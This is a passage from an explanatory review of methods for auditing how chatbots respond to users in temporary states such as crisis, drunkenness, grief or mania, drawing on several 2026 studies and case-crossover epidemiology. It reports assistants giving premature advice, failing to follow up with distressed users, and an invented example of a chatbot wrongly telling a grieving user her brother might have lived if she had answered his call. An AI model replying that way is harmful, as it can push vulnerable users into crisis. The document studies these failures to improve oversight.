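Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026), in *Can I Trust My Body?*, reconstruct three years of the first author's panic disorder from his ChatGPT history, his health records, and accounts from friends, family and professionals. They found 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms between July 2023 and June 2026, with recorded ChatGPT use in 31. An auditor with only the chat log would probably have missed the other 12, or 28%. Some conversations also stopped while the symptoms continued, so his last message did not reliably mark the end of an episode.

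The first author was the patient and also built and coded every timeline. His co-authors never inspected the private logs. He is a researcher who owns monitoring devices and keeps unusually good records, so an auditor would know much less about most people. ChatGPT's models and memory also changed during the three years, which makes it hard to compare his early episodes with his later ones.

### A crisis inserted into real chat histories

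*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated crises using the chat histories of 22 people, who had each donated at least six months of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers condensed each history into topics and facts, which a language model used to play the donor. They varied the simulated donor's health literacy (two levels), everyday tone (six) and tone on health topics (six), which gave 22 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 1,584 simulated users. Each went through three versions of three kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm and anxiety), making 14,256 simulations.

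Each simulation runs for 60 conversations with an assistant that remembers earlier ones. In the first version, nothing unusual happens. In the others, a scripted crisis follows the 30th conversation, and the user either never mentions it again or returns to it one to three times. In half of these returns, the user recovers steadily. In the rest, the user gets stuck, wavers between progress and hopelessness, or claims to be fine while still showing distress.

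All the simulations come from 22 donors, so their number makes the study look larger than it is. Min and colleagues therefore pooled the timing results for each donor before comparing conditions. Of the 22 donors, 18 are under 35.

### A rule for starting and ending an episode

Min and colleagues worked with three mental health professionals to define four recovery states and the advice that suits each one.

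| State | What the user's messages show | Advice that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Acute | Immediate danger or panic | Getting through the moment |
| Settling | Calmer, but still hurting | Getting through the moment |
| Open | Reflecting on the crisis, ready for next steps | Setting up ongoing support |
| Rebuilding | Getting help and returning to routine | Ongoing support or long-term change |

An episode opens with the crisis conversation, and the user starts in the Acute state. A language model marks any evidence of crisis or recovery in each user message, and fixed rules turn these marks into a state. Evidence for a higher state earns one credit, and two credits move the user up one state. A message without evidence, such as "ok" or a change of topic, leaves the credit unchanged. If the user resists a next step ("Counselling won't help"), the model marks a hold, which removes one credit. A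 single acute message returns the user to Acute.

| Message | Mark | Credit | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settling | 1 | Acute |
| 2 | None | 1 | Acute |
| 3 | Settling | 2, then reset to 0 | Settling |
| 4 | Open | 1 | Settling |
| 5 | Hold | 0 | Settling |
| 6 | Open | 1 | Settling |
| 7 | Open | 2, then reset to 0 | Open |
| 8 | Acute | 0 | Acute |

This user needed seven messages to reach Open and lost that state after one. Returning takes fewer messages, because one piece of evidence is enough to restore a state the user has already reached in the same episode. A bare "I'm fine now" right after an acute message can't move the user up on its own.

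Min and colleagues made the return to Acute quick because people remain vulnerable after a crisis subsides. But the quick return also makes the rule sensitive to false alarms. If the model wrongly marked 2% of messages as acute, and the errors were independent, a user who sent 50 messages would have a 64% chance of at least one false return to Acute.

Two people checked the model's marks. They agreed with its crisis code 82.5% of the time. The kappa was 0.57, which is only moderate for a code that can undo all earlier progress. They agreed with the direction of the recovery marks 69.4% of the time, but this check was lenient, because a checker who would have chosen "Open" could still accept the model's choice of "Rebuilding".

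The rule would need changes before an auditor could use it on ordinary logs. It ignores elapsed time, so if Mara had a crisis in April and then asked only about recipes and tax forms, she would still be classed as Acute in December. It also resets the user to Acute whenever a scripted conversation returns to the crisis, even if she has come back to say that therapy is helping. An auditor could limit how long a user stays Acute without mentioning the crisis, and let a returning user start in the last state she reached.

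### Advice that comes too soon

Min and colleagues call advice premature if it requires more than the user is ready for, such as proposing a course of therapy to someone in the middle of a panic attack. They compared advice after a crisis with advice in calm stretches of the same simulated history, matched for type of topic, position and most common recovery state. Premature advice made up 7.4% of the advice after a crisis and 2.3% in the calm stretches, and the rate was higher after a crisis for every donor.

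Part of the gap could come from other differences that the matching didn't remove. Two stretches with the same most common state can still contain different numbers of Rebuilding turns, and by definition advice can't be premature for a user who is Rebuilding.

The assistant's advice was most often premature when users were stuck. When a user returned to the crisis and then withdrew, 18.4% of it was premature, compared with 10.1% when the user was recovering steadily.

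Only 1.8% of the assessed conversations contained something the clinicians considered unproductive. But when users never returned to the crisis, 59% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 83% of those about anxiety lacked support that the clinicians expected from the assistant. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or help plan next steps. An auditor who counted only harmful replies would have missed most of these failures.

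These figures come from one assistant, built on the open-weight model Gemma 4, and users who followed a script. They don't measure how often real people stall or whether premature advice hurts them.

### Momentary states and standing risk

Chu and colleagues' June 2026 study involves real users but does not identify when any crisis occurred. In the part that follows people over time, 110 participants talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Users donated the logs of the Character.AI and Replika conversations. From these roughly 47,000 turns, the researchers estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply in each user state.

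Sorting by state showed that GPT-4.1 became less likely over the four weeks to ask distressed users a follow-up question. The probability fell by about six percentage points a week when the distress had an external cause, such as an argument, and by about eight points when it came from within. The mix of user states did not detectably change, so an auditor who only counted distressed messages would have missed the decline. A separate analysis of simple reply counts confirmed the decline for external distress, but the decline for internal distress was not statistically significant.

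When distress had an external cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question if the user's questionnaire scores placed them in the group with higher depression, anxiety and loneliness. About 19% of coded user messages expressed this kind of distress. If the gap existed only there, an auditor who averaged over all replies would see a difference of about five points. On Replika, high-risk users received more follow-up questions when their distress was internal, so the finding for GPT-4.1 does not hold for chatbots in general.

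Chu and colleagues treat the differences between groups as exploratory. They had enough data for 518 comparisons, but only five passed their strictest test, and those concerned what people talked about, not psychological risk. The risk groups may also not be very stable. The standard depression and anxiety questionnaires they used, the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, ask about the past two weeks, so someone in the high-risk group may just have had a bad two weeks.

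The few very long Replika conversations would also distort any rate pooled over all turns, because Replika supplies 56% of them. The researchers resampled whole conversations to allow for this, but warn that their margins of error may still be too narrow.

A questionnaire score can still help predict who will come back in distress. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, people with higher depression scores devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for others, and were more likely to return to the subject from month to month.

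*Beyond Her* (2026) sorted users of role-play companion chatbots into four vulnerability profiles and followed them through a week of use and the week after. Depression scores in the mildly distressed group fell somewhat during use but rose again once the chats ended. A study that stopped at the last chat would have missed the rise. The evidence is uncertain because the published test statistic (Z = 1.05) does not match the p-value of 0.040. The statistic may be a misprint for 2.05, which would match.

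### Each person as their own control

Groups of users may also differ in ways nobody measured, a problem that the case-crossover design largely avoids. Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2022), in *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design*, explain it with a study of exercise and heart attacks. In a simplified version, researchers ask each patient about two times: the hour before the heart attack and the same hour a day earlier. Patients who exercised at both times, or at neither, drop out of the calculation. The estimate is

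ratio = patients who exercised only before the attack ÷ patients who exercised only at the earlier time

The original study estimated a ratio of 5.9, which suggests that the risk of a heart attack is about six times as high just after vigorous exercise.

In a chat log, a harmful reply corresponds to the heart attack and the temporary state to the exercise. In an invented example, an auditor finds 200 users who each received a harmful reply, and compares each harmful reply with one earlier, harmless reply to the same user.

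| | Drunk at the earlier reply | Sober at the earlier reply |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk just before the harmful reply | 4 | 30 |
| Sober just before the harmful reply | 6 | 160 |

The ratio is 30 ÷ 6 = 5, so replies appear to be about five times as likely to be harmful when the user is drunk. However, the estimate is based on only 36 of the 200 people, and anyone who was drunk every time they wrote contributes nothing to it.

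The auditor must compare each harmful reply with earlier replies to the same user. A person can have a heart attack at any hour but can receive a harmful reply only while using the chatbot. If the auditor compared the hour of each harmful reply with a random earlier hour, drunkenness would look dangerous partly because people like Mara write much more when they drink.

The design's usual conditions are that the event happens suddenly, the exposure's effect is brief and the same for everyone, the exposure does not become more or less common over time, and no other changing factor affects both the exposure and the event. Shahn and colleagues show that the estimate can also be wrong when something else raises the risk of the event at several times, such as a blood clot forming before a heart attack. In a chat log, a conversation that has already gone badly could distort the estimate in the same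 way. Shahn and colleagues conclude that the design is better for testing whether an exposure has any effect than for estimating the effect's size.

### Choosing the comparison reply

Drunk conversations probably cluster on weekend nights, when people also write about different things. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* deals with a similar problem by comparing the day of each suicide with the same weekday in the other weeks of that month. For a death on Monday 8 March 2010, the comparison days are 1, 15, 22 and 29 March. An auditor could likewise compare a Saturday night with other Saturday nights.

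The Swedish study can use later days for comparison because a suicide cannot change the date of the anniversary of a parent's death. But a harmful reply can change the user's state for days, so an auditor should compare it only with earlier replies. That can bias the result because, as *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* explains, if an exposure is becoming more common, earlier periods will contain less of it. If a chatbot's users drank more as the holidays approached, the audit would overstate how badly the chatbot treated drunk users.

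*Medication safety research by observational study design* describes the case-time-control design, which uses people without the event to estimate the trend. Suppose that among users who received no harmful reply, 25 were drunk only at the later of two matched times and 20 only at the earlier one. The trend alone then produces a ratio of 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25, and dividing the uncorrected estimate of 5 by 1.25 gives a corrected estimate of 4.

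The two moments also have to be far enough apart. *Prescription medicine use by pedestrians* left a gap of between 30 and 119 days so that a medicine taken in one period would not carry over into the other. Drunkenness needs a much shorter gap. *Alcohol Abuse and Suicide Attempt in Iran*, which studied 305 people treated at a Tehran hospital, counted drinking in the six hours before the attempt. If an auditor compared Mara's drunken Saturday with the Saturday before, the pair would help estimate the effect of drunkenness but not of grief, because she was grieving on both nights. To estimate the effect of grief, the auditor would need a comparison from before her brother's death, when she may also have been using an older version of the chatbot.

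### When the chatbot helps to cause the state

Suppose Mara is calm when she asks a chatbot about her brother's last call. It replies that he might have lived if she had picked up, and she writes back in despair. An auditor who labelled the whole conversation "crisis" would record a harmful reply to a user already in crisis. But Mara was calm when the reply arrived, and the reply may have started the crisis.

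An auditor has to determine the user's state as it was before the reply being judged. Min and colleagues did this by giving their labelling model up to 12 earlier user messages and the assistant's previous reply, but never the reply being scored. They note that this makes the label independent of that advice, but not of the earlier conversation. A later message can still help if it refers back to an earlier time. If a user writes at ten o'clock that she has been drinking since six, the auditor can label the nine o'clock replies as sent to someone who had been drinking.

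Even with correct labels, a separate harm rate for each state would leave out part of the damage. The cruel reply would count once, under "calm". If the chatbot then sent Mara 20 kind replies during the crisis it had helped to cause, those replies would lower the harm rate for users in crisis. The auditor should also compare how often calm users enter a crisis after harmful replies and after harmless ones. A difference would not prove that the harmful replies caused the crises, because a user who is already close to a crisis may ask questions that are harder to answer well.

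Some users' logs contain no period from before the crisis to compare. The 13-year-old in Aquilina's report had been writing to her chatbot for about three months before anyone recognised her mania, so she may have written even her apparently calm messages while the mania was already developing.

### When people stop writing

Some people may stop messaging the chatbot when they are at their worst. The chatbot sends no replies during that time, so the gap does not change the harm rate among the replies it did send, but it can make an episode look shorter than it was.

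Evidence on non-response during a crisis comes mainly from phone studies. Participants interviewed for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* suggested that people in a suicidal crisis often will not answer a prompt, some because they feel too detached or overwhelmed and others because they don't want to be stopped. Yet one participant who attempted suicide twice during the study had reported his plans beforehand.

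Two studies found no link between missed prompts and suicidal thoughts or events. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, participants answered 85% of prompts over a week, and their earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict which ones they missed. But people's earlier answers may be a poor guide to how they felt when they stopped answering. *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents* found no link between missed weekly surveys and suicidal events. But only 11 adolescents had such an event, and the results were compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 3.

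An auditor can at least show how much the users who stop writing could change the result. Suppose 100 users enter a crisis. Two weeks later, 50 of them write calmly, 20 are still in crisis and 30 write nothing. Among those who write, 71% appear to have recovered. The true share of all 100 could be from 50%, if none of the silent users has recovered, to 80%, if all of them have.

### How long to keep a label

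A chatbot that stores information about a user's crisis can use it in later conversations, and its makers have to decide for how long. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The company keeps them "only for a limited time" but does not say how long.

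In OpenAI's tests, which imitated difficult cases, safe replies across several conversations increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, OpenAI's wider changes to the model's training and policies increased safe replies by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, as with its 2025 figures, so the share of replies that were still unsafe is unknown.

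The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a note can affect conversations until the note expires. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mara's drinking would not qualify by itself, nor would a manic user's week without sleep.

A simple model shows why one time limit can't suit every state. If episodes have an average length L and are equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that one is still going on after a time t is

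chance = e^(−t/L)

This falls to 10% when t is about 2.3 times L. The average lengths below are the ones assumed earlier for weekly counts.

| State | Average length | Time until the chance falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Severe suicidal thoughts | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Drunkenness | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| Mania | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Acute grief | 22 weeks | 51 weeks |

Under a 30-day limit, a "drunk" label would last for weeks after the user had sobered up, while a "grieving" label would expire when the user still had an 82% chance of grieving. Real episodes don't end at a constant rate, and drunkenness ends much more predictably than a constant rate would imply. New messages should also count for more than elapsed time. If Mara writes in July that she is sleeping well and looking forward to a trip, her message is better evidence of her current state than any formula.

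Suicidal thoughts often return, so a company may have good reason to remember that a user had them for longer than seven hours. It should then record "had suicidal thoughts this month", which can help estimate the user's later risk, rather than "is suicidal", which may soon be false.

### Linking conversations and protecting privacy

Following a person through a crisis requires linking their conversations, and the linked record reveals far more about them than any single message. Min and colleagues write that collecting such histories endangers privacy, but that without them nobody can evaluate chatbots as people use them.

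Companies face a similar conflict over cyberattacks, which can also span several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers who use its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions and sends the company only a narrow warning. According to OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention*, staff cannot read the underlying text even when the system flags it. OpenAI designed the system for business customers, not consumer ChatGPT users.

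Neither thirty days of data nor a warning without the text would be enough to audit temporary states. Thirty days would cover Mara's drunken night and several ordinary Saturdays, but only about a fifth of the time she was grieving. The warning would protect her privacy, but an outside auditor could not check whether it was correct.

People may also disclose less if they know that a system records their state and acts on it. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, 48 of 81 participants (59%) said they had altered their reports of suicidal thoughts during a monitored study. If chatbot users did the same, a record meant to protect them could make their next crisis harder to detect.

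A case-crossover audit could limit the data that leaves the company. The company would label users' states and match the replies on its own systems, then publish only the four counts in a table like the one for drunk and sober users. Auditors could check the labelling on conversations donated by volunteers, like those from Min and colleagues' 22 donors. But people willing to share months of private messages may write about their crises more openly than others, so the labels could be less accurate for everyone else.
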